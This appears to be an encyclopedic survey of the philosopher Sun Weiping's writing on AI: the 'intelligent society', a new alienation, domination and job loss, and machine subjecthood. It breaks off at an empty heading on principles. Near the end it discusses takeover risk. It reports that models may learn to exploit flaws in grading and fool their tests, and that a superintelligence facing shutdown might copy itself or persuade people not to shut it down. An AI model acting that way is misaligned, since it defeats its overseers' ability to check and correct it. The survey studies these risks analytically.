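# Sun Weiping on the philosophy and ethics of artificial intelligence

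## Sun Weiping's posts, theory of value and idea of an intelligent society

Sun Weiping (孙伟平) is a Chinese philosopher at Shanghai University who writes on value theory, Marxist philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI). Sun argues that AI is creating a new form of society, the "intelligent society" (智能社会), and with it a "new alienation" in which people fall under the power of systems they built, lose their place in work and become unsure what separates them from machines. The argument draws on value theory, Sun's earlier field, and on Marx's account of alienated labour.

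### Posts and projects

Sun lectured at Chongqing University in April 2024. According to the university's *The 49th Red Rock Lecture Series* (2024), Sun is a Distinguished Weichang Scholar Professor at Shanghai University and a professor in the School of Marxism of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Sun was previously editor-in-chief of the journal *World Philosophy* and deputy director of the Institute of Philosophy at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's leading research body for the humanities and social sciences. Sun is also a vice president of the Chinese Association for Dialectical Materialism and chairs its committee on the philosophy of value.

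Sun's papers list three affiliations at Shanghai University: the Department of Philosophy in 2022, then the School of Marxism and the Institute of Intelligent Philosophy and Culture (智能哲学与文化研究院) in 2024. The department and the school belong to the same faculty of social sciences. The Chongqing biography does not mention Sun heading any of the three.

Two of Sun's 2024 papers acknowledge grant 19ZDA018 from China's National Social Science Fund (国家社科基金). The grant is probably for a study of frontier problems of AI in Marxist philosophy, since that is topic 18 on the Fund's 2019 list of major projects. Sun probably leads the project, because Chongqing University credits Sun with two major projects of the Fund. However, the university doesn't give their titles, and neither the list nor the papers' funding notes name a project head.

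### Value theory

Value theory, or axiology, is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes things good or worth pursuing, and for whom. The protein content of a bag of peanuts, for example, is a fact that doesn't depend on who opens the bag. Whether the peanuts are good is a separate question, since they are a cheap meal for a hiker but could kill a child with a peanut allergy. Only the person differs between the two cases, so some philosophers locate value in the relation between a subject (here, a being with needs and purposes) and an object that serves or harms it.

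That relational view has a strong following in China. In *"To Be" of Value*, Sun Meitang (2013), a different philosopher from Sun Weiping, describes "relation theory" as the leading edge of the Chinese field. He wants to extend it to how value arises and takes effect as subject and object interact. Sun Weiping wrote the chapter on value and time in the same volume.

The field is young and has political origins. Wu Xiangdong (2018), in *Chinese Philosophy of Value over the Past Four Decades*, traces it to reflection on the Cultural Revolution and to the needs of the reform era. The direct trigger was the debate of the late 1970s over the standard of truth, in which the reformers held that practice has to decide what is true. In Wu's account, research then moved from value to evaluation, and from there to values, in particular the "core socialist values" of official doctrine. The peanuts can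 illustrate all three concepts. Their value for the child is what they would do to the child. The child's belief that they are a treat is a mistaken evaluation. A household rule that safety comes before pleasure is one of the household's values.

### From value to AI

The Chongqing biography lists "axiology and philosophy of intelligence" as Sun's main areas. It mentions 15 monographs but gives no titles, so the dated papers are the better guide to how one interest led to the other. The chapter on value and time dates from 2013, the grant topic on AI from 2019, and the paper on alienation from 2022. Two papers on AI and the Chongqing lecture followed in 2024. The lecture was about work that machines do, according to Chongqing University's *"Labor" of Intelligent Systems and Its Social Consequences* (2024).

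The relational view suggests one reason a value theorist would make this move, although it is an inference that Sun reasoned this way. If value requires both a subject and an object, a machine that starts to act on its own is hard to classify. For example, a program that picks a research question, reads the literature and drafts an answer is less clearly an object than a hammer is.

Sun takes up this case in *基于智能系统的人文学科"研究奇点"及其引申问题* (2024), which discusses a possible "research singularity" in the humanities, the point at which intelligent systems surpass human researchers there. Sun thinks that point may arrive, because such systems can already carry out research on their own in a certain sense and have advantages that humans lack, though they also have limitations. Most of the questions Sun then raises are about standing and worth: by what standard anyone would know that the point had come,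 whether the system counts as the subject of the research, who owns the results, and who is still a qualified researcher. A philosopher of value can contribute to each of these questions, which a faster machine would not settle.

### Alienation in Marx

Alienation, in Marx, is the condition in which what people make or do becomes a power over them. Someone who bakes a cake for a friend's birthday chooses the recipe, sets the pace and gives the cake away as their own. If the same person works on a factory line, placing one cherry on each cake as the belt goes past, the belt sets the pace and the cakes belong to the company. The profit pays for a faster belt, so by working harder the worker strengthens the thing that drives them.

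In the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts* of 1844, Marx distinguished four sides of alienation. Workers lose control of the product, which someone else owns, and of their own activity, which they carry out under compulsion and only for the wage. They also lose the capacity for free and conscious making, which Marx took to be distinctively human, and they come to face other people as rivals or masters. Marx argued that the product confronts the worker as an alien power because it belongs to another human being, and that the power is that person's rather than nature's or the product's own.

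Marx applied this view to machinery. In *《资本论》的机器观对理解人工智能应用的多重启示*, a study of what *Capital* can teach about AI, Xiao Feng stresses that Marx criticised the capitalist use of machines, which put some people out of work and alienated the labour of the rest. Xiao sees AI as a continuation of mechanisation, in which machines first took over physical power and AI extends this to mental functions. Xiao also likens today's fears of AI to the earlier fear of machines.

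Sun applies the concept of alienation differently from Marx. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (2022), the alien force is AI itself, and people become "vassals" of a high-speed intelligent social system. There is no mention of who owns that system. This may be a real departure from Marx or only a difference in emphasis. Sun's idea of the intelligent society could help show which, since it describes what kind of system this is.

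### The intelligent society

Sun sets out the idea of an intelligent society in *论作为新型技术社会形态的智能社会* (2024; English title *On the Intelligent Society as a New Form of Technological Social Form*). A technological social form (技术社会形态) is a type of society classified by its leading technology. In the abstract, Sun lists these forms in order as fishing and hunting, agricultural, industrial and now intelligent society, and calls the arrival of intelligent society an epoch-making change.

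Sun credits futurists and similar thinkers with anticipating the intelligent society under other names: "post-industrial society", "knowledge society", "information society", "network society" and "knowledge-value society". The first is best known from the American sociologist Daniel Bell, who in the 1970s described an economy moving from manufacturing to services and expert knowledge. Sun treats all five terms as descriptions of the same thing. This is a substantive choice because the terms emphasize different causes: changes in the work people do, in what firms trade, or in how people connect.

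Sun defines an intelligent society as one in which information and intelligent technologies spread through the economy, politics, culture and social life, and an "intelligent paradigm" (智能主义范式) guides, transforms and moulds society as they spread. A paradigm here is a general pattern for how to do things. The industrial counterpart would be the habit of running schools, offices and even kitchens like factories, with fixed hours, standard parts and a division of tasks. A society could own many machines without that habit. Likewise, under Sun's definition, a society with many computers is not an intelligent society unless the intelligent paradigm also shapes it.

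Four features mark it off from the earlier forms: digitalisation, virtualisation, the spread of machine intelligence (智能化), and human-machine collaboration or integration. A hospital, for example, might store a patient's history as data, hold the consultation by video, use software to read the scan, and have the doctor and the software reach the diagnosis together. The Chinese abstract describes the fourth feature as "collaboration or integration" (人机协同或人机一体化), while the English has only "integration". The Chinese wording leaves open a large difference for a philosopher worried about human standing. In collaboration, the human and the machine remain separate parties, and one can still overrule the other, which may not be possible under integration.

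### Does the classification explain anything?

*迈向智能社会* (Towards an Intelligent Society), a book chapter from Tsinghua University Press, opens with the helpful observation that people divide history into stages according to what they believe drives it. Classifying societies by technology therefore suggests that technology drives history, which still needs an argument.

Sun's four features do little to explain why an intelligent society arises. Digitalisation, virtualisation and machine intelligence describe the technology in use, so a society classed by its intelligent technology will show them by definition. Only the fourth feature concerns what happens to people. The "intelligent paradigm" is a better candidate for a cause, provided that someone can identify it independently of its effects. If it is just a name for the way intelligent societies organise themselves, attributing that organisation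 to the paradigm only repeats the description. A classification can still be useful without an explanation, as Linnaeus's was a century before Darwin explained why plants and animals fall into groups. But Sun's sequence of societies does not explain why industrial society gives way to intelligent society, or why this happens sooner in one country than in another.

Shi Ying (2024), in *技术驱动的社会转型与中国特色社会学学科发展*, a paper on technology-driven social change and Chinese sociology, does explain how technology changes society. Shi argues that revolutions in science and changes in industry alter how a society uses time and space, how it is structured and how it runs. The ultimate source of the change, in Shi's account, is the release and mutual conversion of matter, energy and information. Shi adds that productive power grows by addition in agricultural society, by multiplication in industrial society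 and exponentially in intelligent society.

This is bolder than Sun's scheme and easier to criticise. Repeated multiplication already produces exponential growth, as in a quantity that doubles every decade. The last two stages therefore differ only if the industrial "multiplier" is a one-off boost, such as a loom that lets one weaver do the work of ten, while the intelligent kind compounds. That version of the claim could at least be checked against productivity figures, unlike the bare sequence of stages.

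Shi also differs from Sun in making the intelligent society a higher stage of the information society, whereas Sun takes "information society" to be an older name for the intelligent society. In Shi's view, China is going through two overlapping and uneven transitions at once, from agriculture to industry and from industry to information. Li Youmei (2025), in *数字时代多社会形态叠加与新公共性的再思索*, goes further and argues that several social forms exist side by side in China today, within a highly compressed span of time. If that is right, "intelligent society" describes only part of Chinese life, more developed in some places than in others, and a farmer, an assembly worker and a programmer in one province may live in three forms of society at once. The sequence would still give the order in which the forms appeared, but it could no longer be used to determine which form a given country is in.

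Wei Xu (2025) nevertheless calls the intelligent society an inevitable prospect of human modernisation, while acknowledging that its full shape is still unclear. It is hard to see how anyone could know that such a society is inevitable without a clearer idea of what it will be.

### Technology and the relations of production

Marx is best known for classifying societies instead by their relations of production, meaning who owns the land, tools and factories, who works for whom, and who gets the product. On this basis Marxists distinguish slave, feudal, capitalist and socialist societies. But the technological sequence also has a basis in Marx. He wrote in *Capital* that economic epochs differ less in what people make than in how they make it and with what instruments, and in *The Poverty of Philosophy* he linked the hand-mill to the feudal lord and the steam-mill to the industrial capitalist.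 In his mature theory, the forces of production (tools, skills, knowledge) grow until the existing relations hold them back, and the conflict between the two drives historical change. Sun's technological form belongs to the forces of production.

The two classifications can therefore be combined. Manchester in 1850 and California today are both capitalist, but only California is an intelligent society. *人类智能文明新形态*, on new forms of "intelligent civilisation", combines the two explicitly. It argues that capitalist intelligent civilisation has the advantage of an early start, while socialism can give intelligent civilisation more room to develop. The claim about socialism is a forecast that has not yet been tested.

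Scholars disagree about which of the two classifications provides the explanation. Several Chinese Marxists choose relations of production. Yuan Wei, in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* (Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?), traces AI's benefits and risks to its applications, and those applications to the mode of production. Xiao Feng (2021), in *从机器悖论到智能悖论*, describes an "intelligence paradox" that adds new layers to the old paradox of the machine. In Xiao's account, capital once used machines to appropriate the forces of nature. Now it also appropriates science and data, and exploitation becomes more pervasive and harder to see. Xiao concludes that only changing the capitalist system can remove the paradox. Wang Shuixing, in *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"*, also finds the social root of AI's alienating effects in its capitalist use, and rejects the phrase "new alienation".

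Sun still uses Marxist vocabulary. In a survey of recent Marxist scholarship on the Marxism Research Network, Sun speaks of the "basic social contradictions" of the intelligent era and of turning them into a force for development. In Chinese Marxism that phrase normally refers to two related conflicts, one between productive forces and relations of production and the other between a society's economic base and its political and cultural institutions. So Sun probably regards the technological classification as an addition to Marx's.

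Even so, the two approaches predict different things. Suppose two delivery companies run the same dispatch software, which assigns every job and times every rider. Outside investors own one company, and the riders own the other and vote on the software's settings. If the trouble lies in the technology and its paradigm, riders at both companies should feel much the same loss of control. If it lies in the relations of production, the riders who own their company should be clearly better off, and the remedy would be to change who owns and governs the system. The result could also be mixed, since the riders might vote for easier targets but still spend each hour following instructions from a screen.

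## How AI comes to dominate people and take their work, in Sun's account

Sun's argument about a new alienation appeared in Chinese in December 2020, in the journal 中国社会科学 (*Social Sciences in China*), and a paper with the same title followed in English in 2022. The English abstract states the charges about domination and work in one sentence each and leaves several premises unstated.

### Rule by infrastructure

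Sun argues that because intelligent technology is the basic technical support for all of society, it dominates people, openly or covertly.

Dependence alone doesn't amount to domination. A city depends on its water pipes, but the pipes don't dominate the residents, because they don't make decisions about them. The argument therefore needs two more premises: that intelligent systems make or steer decisions about people, and that people have no practical way to refuse or contest those decisions. The first is easy to grant, but whether the second holds depends on the case. A job applicant whom screening software rejects can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use the same software, the applicant will get the same result at most firms. "Domination" fits this last situation well because the technology is used throughout society.

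The abstract doesn't define open and covert domination. On a natural reading, an app controls a driver openly when it orders him down a certain road, and covertly when its map leaves out the other roads. In a later paper on AI and alienation, *人工智能时代人的多重异化问题探究*, Wu Feiyan and Zheng Yiming (2025) make a weaker claim, that algorithms give people a *sense* of being bound and controlled. The driver with the incomplete map has no such sense. If domination can be covert, surveys of how people feel can't settle whether it exists, and researchers have to examine what the systems do.

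Marx's factory worker also serves a machine that sets the pace, but knows where the machine is, who owns it and when the shift ends. The system Sun describes extends beyond the workplace. The same person meets it as an employee, a borrower, a patient and a reader of news, and it also reaches people who sell no labour, such as pensioners. The exploitation in Xiao's "intelligence paradox" also reaches into people's psychology and senses, but Xiao blames capital for it. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026) are closer to Sun in *社会生产的自动化及其后果*, a critique of automation. They argue that control technologies sustain a picture of society, and that this picture now has power over the relations between people.

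Zhang Yongxue (2024), in *从自动化技术到生成式人工智能*, compared how automation and AI affect workers with different levels of cognitive skill. Low-skilled workers faced stronger technical control, while Zhang found no significant effect on high-skilled workers. This supports Sun's charge for low-skilled workers, but suggests that "human beings" is too broad a description of the people whom technology dominates, at least at work.

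### From a lost job to an empty life

Sun argues that intelligent systems constantly replace human work. The people they replace, the "digital poor", gradually lose the opportunities and the worth that labour offers. The global economic and social system then excludes them, and their existence becomes, in Sun's words, "empty and absurd".

Each step depends on a further condition. Losing a job leads to lasting joblessness only if the economy offers no other work that the person can do. Joblessness leads to exclusion only where paid work is the main way to get an income and a place in society. A retired teacher who has a pension and sings in a choir has both without a job. Exclusion makes life empty only if people have no other source of purpose. These conditions can fail separately. For example, a generous public income could prevent exclusion without making life less empty.

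Sun's account differs from Marx's more sharply on work than on domination. In Marx's theory, capitalists need the factory workers they exploit, so workers can hurt them by striking. Even the unemployed serve as a "reserve army" whose competition holds wages down and whom employers rehire in a boom. Chongqing University's account of Sun's 2024 lecture describes some of the people at risk as "less exploitable", which probably means that nobody could make a profit by hiring them. They would gain nothing by striking. If that is what Sun means, it is the most original part of the argument about work, because it describes a group with less bargaining power than the workers Marx wrote about.

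It is also awkward for a Marxist, because Marx wrote in 1844 that workers under capitalism feel unhappy in their work and deny themselves in it, so losing such work could be a release. Sun has to hold that even alienated work gives people something worth keeping. Some evidence for this comes from the early 1930s, when Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers had far more free time, yet they borrowed fewer library books and withdrew from clubs and politics. They were also very poor, so the study can't fully separate the effects of losing work from those of losing money.

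Hu and Wang describe a similar emptiness but give it a different cause. They argue that AI has automated the production of meaning as well as of goods, and that this leads to a "transparent nihilism". People with secure jobs could suffer from it too, so giving everyone a job would not cure it.

### Machine poets and the unemployment forecast

According to Chongqing University, Sun argued in the 2024 lecture that intelligent systems advance by entirely different rules from those governing the evolution of species and the growth of human labour capacity. Sun then compared their labour with human labour in domain, attitude and status. "Attitude" presumably means that machines don't get bored or need time off. The main example was culture, particularly poetry and music, where Sun treated intelligent systems as primary agents of production.

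The example weakens a common reassurance about automation, that machines will take the dull work and people will move up to something better. Sun offered part of this reassurance in a 2017 article that Yuan quotes, where Sun wrote that AI can take over repetitive, monotonous and heavy jobs and free people from toxic or dangerous ones. If machines also compose songs, less of the better work is left for people. Some creative work will remain, because audiences may care who made it. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters, although programs have beaten the best players for decades.

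Sun also forecast that automation in manufacturing, together with industrial upgrading, will inevitably cause a surge in structural unemployment, a lasting mismatch between the available jobs and the people looking for work. An example is a welder living in a town that is hiring only nurses. The lecture also covered "technological unemployment", in which machines eliminate the jobs themselves. The two need different responses, because retraining as a nurse would help the welder only until machines could do nursing too. Sun calls the surge structural, which suggests the milder problem, but the example of machine poets suggests that the jobs themselves could disappear. The university's account gives no size or date for the surge, so later figures can only show whether structural unemployment rose.

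### Wang Shuixing and Yuan Wei on capital

Wang replies directly to Sun in a 2022 paper. Wang lists the "new alienation" among the doomsday theories about AI, along with the singularity and the "useless class", and cites Sun's 2020 article in a footnote. Wang cites the article in a second footnote when calling the new alienation a mere episode in the advance of history.

Wang argues that AI is a "new confirmation" of human nature. The idea comes from Marx, who held that people see their own powers in the things they make. On this view, a machine that reasons is impressive evidence of what its makers can do. Wang thinks AI can replace ordinary labour without replacing human beings, who will still do work that needs intuition, taste, feeling and imagination. Such work enriches the people who do it. Where AI does make workers superfluous, Wang blames capital, which uses AI to exploit them in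 a more hidden way.

Wang gives no employment figures to support the optimistic half of this argument. He counts the gig and platform economies among the sources of freer labour, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang's finding that technology controls low-skilled workers more tightly. The paper also assumes that creative work is reserved for humans, which Sun's machine poets put in doubt. Wang concedes, among other things, that alienation will persist throughout the transition to communism. Sun and Wang therefore disagree less about present harms than about their cause and whether the benefits outweigh them.

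In *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思*, Wang (2021) defends Marx's labour theory of value and considers whether machines "labour" at all. The paper's reference list includes Sun's 2020 article on the intelligent society, but its footnotes do not name Sun. Wang begins with a January 2020 case in which a Shenzhen court held that an article written by Tencent's software was a work under copyright law. Wang reads the ruling as confirming the rights of the program's owner, not as showing that the program creates value. People supply both the purpose of the work and the data it draws on, so the machine's activity is an extension of theirs.

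In Marx's theory, only living human labour adds new value to a commodity. Suppose ten people make 100 chairs a day by hand, then 1,000 a day with a machine. Each day they still add the value of ten days' labour, so the labour in each chair falls from a tenth of a day to a hundredth. The machine adds no new value, but passes a little of its own value to each chair as it wears out.

This could all be true without undermining Sun's argument. Wang uses "value" to mean an economic quantity, but the worth that the digital poor lose is what work gives to the person doing it. If the machine lets one person make the original 100 chairs, nine people lose their jobs, even if the machine creates no value in Wang's sense.

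Wang has two further arguments that bear more directly on jobs. First, unmanned factories do not really exist, because engineers fill the control rooms behind the empty shop floor. This shows that some human work remains, but not how much. Second, machines do not buy products, so if they replaced all workers, nobody would buy what they made. This is a good reason to expect trouble in such an economy, but it does not rule out that outcome, particularly when each firm saves money by cutting its own staff and none is responsible for total demand. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang says AI may replace all the labour people do to survive, which is at least as much replacement as Sun expects.

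Yuan submitted the paper on whether AI will rule or serve people in October 2020, two months before Sun's appeared, so it is not a reply to Sun. In part of the paper, Yuan argues that AI cannot rule humans because it cannot engage in "practice", which requires purpose, creativity and self-awareness. The claim about creativity was already doubtful, because AlphaGo, one of Yuan's examples, had played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professionals found original and strong. Later systems have made the claim untenable. A system can also dominate people in Sun's sense without self-awareness, as a factory belt can.

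Yuan's argument about ownership is better. Workers who have nothing to sell but their labour lose their livelihood when a machine can do their job. If the whole society owned the machine, it would give them free time instead. On this view, unemployment comes from the capitalist use of AI, which Yuan expects to displace more people than earlier machines did because it can also do mental work. Other Marxists describe the effect on workers' incomes. Yang, in *The Distribution Paradox of Capitalist Intelligentization and Its Alternatives*, writes that AI has a "capital bias", meaning that it reduces the demand for labour, holds down wages and shrinks labour's share of income. Zhang Guosheng (2022), in *马克思机器大生产理论在数字经济时代的实践与启示*, compares nineteenth-century Britain with the United States since 1980 and finds that in both, productivity rose quickly while workers' incomes stagnated. Both countries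 were capitalist, however, so the comparison can't show what effect the machines would have had under different ownership.

Sun could answer some of these objections from the text. The abstract says that AI "splits into its own opposites", which allows for large benefits, and it refers to risks that are "existing or imminent", so a list of AI's benefits does not refute Sun's account. On domination, Sun could add that a public owner can run an opaque system as easily as a private owner can. The lecture likewise traces unemployment to automation and industrial upgrading, which socialist governments also pursue. But neither the abstract nor the university's account of the lecture explains why people who lose their work should also lose their income and their place in society. Yuan explains that step, and Sun would do well to adopt the explanation.

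Liu Weibing and Li Wenbo (2025) combine the two views in *人工智能时代劳动解放的限度与效度*, a paper on the limits of freeing labour through AI. They hold that AI makes it more feasible for workers to direct their own labour but also produces new kinds of alienated labour. They think open-source communities offer some resistance but cannot break capital's control of the technology.

### A clerk in a call centre

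Lin, an invented clerk who answers calls for a bank, illustrates both charges. Software assigns each call, suggests the next sentence, scores Lin's tone of voice and reports long breaks. Lin knows about the scores, so this control is open. Without Lin's knowledge, the software also sends the angriest callers to the clerks with the lowest scores, and the supervisor can't explain why Lin's scores keep falling. Marx would recognise most of this. Sun's addition appears when Lin applies for a flat and the letting agency's software, which uses purchased data on job stability, rejects the application.

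Meanwhile, the recordings of Lin's calls help train a system that can handle routine questions. The forum post *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human and pennies with an AI agent, but also mentions companies that dismissed their call centre staff and soon hired them back. Lin's bank cuts the team by half and keeps the savings. Lin might now find a sales job at lower pay, which is a real loss but keeps Lin in the economy. Lin joins the digital poor only if neither that job nor another turns up and savings and benefits run out.

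Wang and Yuan would point out that the bank's managers chose both the scoring and the cuts. Sun could reply that China's largest banks belong mostly to the state and have the same reason to save on calls.

### What the employment figures show

Call centres are a good test because chatbots now handle the kind of conversation their staff are paid for. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* reports, citing *Fortune*, that call centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, while large American companies cut thousands of support jobs at home.

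The Philippine growth is evidence against any simple forecast that AI will eliminate call-centre jobs. But most of those years came before today's chatbots, and a total for the whole period can't show whether growth slowed after they arrived.

AI may even have helped the Philippine industry. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks that lower language barriers make labour easier to trade across borders. Rogelberg notes that an early AI tool for translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Others quoted in the article expect call centres to survive because of the technology's weaknesses. None of these figures gives a worldwide total, and one country can gain while others lose more. A vacancy in Manila is also no use to a clerk who loses a job in Ohio, and this mismatch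 is structural unemployment in the ordinary sense.

Chinese research is also mixed. Zhang Yongxue found that technology had replaced few of the most or least skilled workers. This counts against Sun's expectation that ordinary labourers will be the main losers, since the least skilled seem more likely to keep their jobs under tighter control than to lose them. Zhang also found that older automation mainly affects industry, whereas large language models mainly affect service workers, especially women, the young, people with professional skills and those of higher social standing. In the lecture, Sun tied the forecast to manufacturing, which may be the wrong sector for the newest systems.

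Other researchers are more pessimistic. In *人工智能技术对我国就业及收入的影响分析*, a study of AI's effects on jobs and incomes in China, Lu Yan and Gui Lincui (2025) warn that mismatched skills may cause structural unemployment and that vulnerable groups will find it harder to get work. In *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间*, Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026) add machines that learn by themselves to a standard economic model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In the original model, an economy is a range of tasks. Machines do the tasks up to a certain threshold, people do the rest, and new tasks keep appearing for people to do. Human work holds up if new tasks appear about as fast as the threshold rises. With self-learning machines, the expected damage to employment becomes more severe, probably because the machines can learn the new tasks too. This result comes from a model, and it matters only to the extent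 that real machines learn new jobs faster than people do.

In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a review of research on AI and inequality, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) conclude that the effects depend on whether firms adopt the technology, which tasks it replaces or assists, and how firms and institutions adjust. They call for better measures of adoption and more research on young people and entry-level jobs. Firms can cut these jobs by hiring fewer people, which a count of layoffs would miss.

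Institutions matter most when unemployment turns into exclusion. The labour economist Cai Fang, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, regards disruption as inevitable and argues that China needs better social welfare and a reformed household registration system to cope with it. Registration ties many public benefits to a person's official home. A migrant who loses a factory job in Shenzhen can therefore lose local benefits as well as a wage, while a registered resident who loses the same job keeps those benefits.

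## Human subjecthood, the risks of advanced machines and the rules Sun proposes

In addition to the charges about domination and work, Sun writes in the 2022 abstract that intelligent robots have blurred the boundary between humans and machines and shaken the position of humans as conscious agents, so that "What is man?" is again a pressing question.

Sun had given the reasoning four years earlier in "Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Principles", a chapter of *Reconstructing Our Orders* (2018), edited by Jin Donghan, then president of Shanghai University. Philosophers have often defined the human essence by a single ability, and Sun goes through the usual candidates. Sun takes it as agreed that machines can think, so thinking does not set humans apart. Making tools may not either, since engineers at a Chinese robot factory already planned to have machines build the robots. The body may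 also stop being a reliable guide. Sun asks whether a patient would be a person or a machine after doctors rewrote the patient's genes and implanted a chip that did part of the remembering.

Sun suggests that people may have to redefine "man", but this would be necessary only if being human required an ability that nothing else has. Biologists class whales as mammals by descent, although whales swim like fish. People could likewise be human by descent and share thinking with machines. The machines instead threaten the special standing that people claimed because they alone could think.

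One experiment offers a little evidence that the line blurs in practice. Hou Naizhen (2022) describes it in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of Chinese work on AI ethics from 2017 to early 2021. The experiment used Jiajia, a conversational robot from the University of Science and Technology of China, and participants clearly felt that it was neither a person nor a thing. This finding is about how people classify robots, which could change even if the robots stayed the same.

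### Are machines subjects, and could they become subjects?

A subject acts on its own purposes, can judge, and can be held responsible. Whether machines are subjects today is a separate question from whether they could become subjects. A third question is whether people can lose their own standing as subjects even if no machine ever becomes one.

Sun is cautious about the status of present machines. The 2018 chapter describes "independent consciousness" as something machines may acquire in the future. In the abstract of *The Subject Status, Rights, Responsibilities and Obligations of Intelligent Robots* (2024), Sun goes further, writing that the autonomous behaviour of robots has "directly shaken" the status of humans as the only subjects, and that humans and robots already compete in some fields, openly or not, for subject status and dominance. But Sun writes only that robots *may* demand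 new identities and claim rights once reserved for humans. A rival claim can unsettle the status of humans before any robot is a subject, so Sun's wording is compatible with humans still being the only subjects.

Sun also wrote an article on AI's status as a subject in 2018 with Dai Yibin, a philosopher at the same university (关于人工智能主体地位的哲学思考). Writing alone two years later, Dai took a position that Sun may not share. According to Hou's summary, Dai argued that robots can't be moral agents, because they can't have mental states, but that they might become moral patients, beings that others can wrong. Dai adapts an idea from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the face of another person makes a moral demand on us. In Dai's view, a robot could be a "quasi-other" if it had language and actively engaged with people, as a care robot might with an old man, or if people had formed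 a meaningful bond with it.

Most of the scholars Hou groups under this question deny that present systems are subjects. Duan Weiwen calls them "pseudo-subjects", designed to imitate the functions of a subject. Liu Yongan thinks they have no conscious experience and therefore no first-person point of view. Wu Tongli disagrees, holding that an AI that judges situations independently and adjusts its rules to them has real autonomy and should count as a moral subject.

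Liu and Wu disagree about how to test whether a machine is a subject. If Liu is right, good conduct can't show that it is, because conduct is visible only from outside. A machine could pass Wu's test without feeling anything. Sun uses a test like Liu's in 2018, when the worry is about machines that gain consciousness, and one closer to Wu's in 2024, when autonomous behaviour alone is enough to undermine the human position. Behaviour is much easier to observe than consciousness, so the 2024 claim is also much easier to support.

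Sun treats conscious machines as a real future possibility. So do Han Min and Zhao Haiming in Hou's survey, who expect people to deal with a sufficiently strong AI as one subject with another. Yang Qingfeng's *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025), published in the journal that had carried Sun's article on the new alienation, states this position most fully. Yang argues against the idea that AI develops continuously, with each system a better tool than the last. In Yang's account, AI breaks with its past when it turns from a tool into an agent. General AI then has "quasi-subjecthood", a compromise term meaning that it has the functions of a subject, and superintelligence might be a full subject.

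Yang's main example is RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that converts images and instructions into robot movements. It could work out which object would serve as an improvised hammer, and Yang counts this as a degree of subjecthood. The example shows that a machine can choose its means, but a person had supplied the goal, and acting on one's own purposes requires choosing at least some goals too. Yang presents the paper as speculation about a possible future, so the weak example doesn't invalidate it, but the step from agent to subject is left with little support.

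Others rule that step out. *人工智能体能否成为道德主体？* (2026), a Marxist paper, derives moral subjecthood from material production, through which people change the world and form themselves, including their capacity to choose values and take responsibility. On this view, AI is a product of that activity and remains a tool. In *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* (2025), Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi also deny, on humanist grounds, that generative AI could be a subject or have dignity. If a machine's origin decides the matter, no improvement in the machine could change the answer. That is hard to accept for abilities such as setting aims and choosing between values, because people could look for these in a machine whatever its history.

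### Losing standing without a rival

People can lose standing even if the sceptics are right about machines. The 2026 Marxist paper contains a good argument for this, although it opposes any moral status for AI. If people treat AI as a moral subject, they hand over their moral judgement, and their capacity for it weakens. Responsibility also appears to belong to the AI, which hides the people who hold power. The paper calls this a new type of alienation. Sun could accept nearly all of this, because the argument requires only that people defer to machines.

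In the 2018 chapter, Sun worries that machines might take over the authority to pass moral judgement, and asks whose conduct people would find more convincing. But Sun also recommends AI assistants that help people make moral decisions. These would remind users to visit their parents, keep appointments and repay debts, and would point out when they break a principle they profess. Although a reminder leaves the decision to the user, someone who follows such advice for ten years may no longer be able to say why it was right.

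Sun even welcomes the prospect that digital records will put almost every move "under the spotlight", because public pressure will then make people behave better. This is an odd position for a critic of covert domination. A clerk who leaves the till alone only because of the camera is acting honestly, but the clerk's own judgement plays little part in the decision.

### The risks Sun names

The most dramatic danger in the chapter is a superintelligence that becomes conscious, improves itself and breaks through the limits its designer set. Sun wonders whether it would copy human greed, take revenge for mistreatment, put people in zoos or wipe them out. Sun concedes that some readers may find this sensational, and so adds a danger that requires no hostile machine, in which an organisation or a single person uses superintelligence to impose a fascist kind of rule. Another danger is the slow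 exclusion of people from work and from the decisions that shape their lives.

Sun gives no probability for any of these catastrophes and mostly raises them as questions. Sun believes machines will surpass human intelligence, but is much less certain that they will turn on people. On timing, Sun says only that AI may surpass humans in every respect by 2045, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts. In the 2024 abstract, Sun still speaks of "huge uncertainties and risks" without estimating them.

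Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries that a takeover could have a more ordinary cause, because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and models can learn to exploit flaws in the grading.

Gradual domination has no decisive moment, and every system involved may do exactly what its owner wants, whereas in a takeover systems escape their owners' control. Sun considers a takeover but ties it to machines gaining independent consciousness, which Christiano's mechanism doesn't need. A regulator who followed Sun might wait for signs of consciousness and miss a model that had learned to fool its tests. The two dangers can also reinforce each other, since a society that had already handed most decisions to machines would find it harder to resist a takeover.

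Sun proposes building error correction and a self-destruct mechanism into superintelligent robots. A robot that accepts malicious commands and departs from human values should recognise this and correct or destroy itself. Zhao Tingyang, another philosopher in Hou's survey, also proposes a self-destruct program, for an AI that could invent languages and reflect on its own system as a whole. But a machine with corrupted values would use those values to judge whether it had gone wrong. Yang points out that a superintelligence facing shutdown might copy itself or persuade people not to shut it down. A self-destruct mechanism would not prevent gradual domination either, because no single machine misbehaves.

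### The principles

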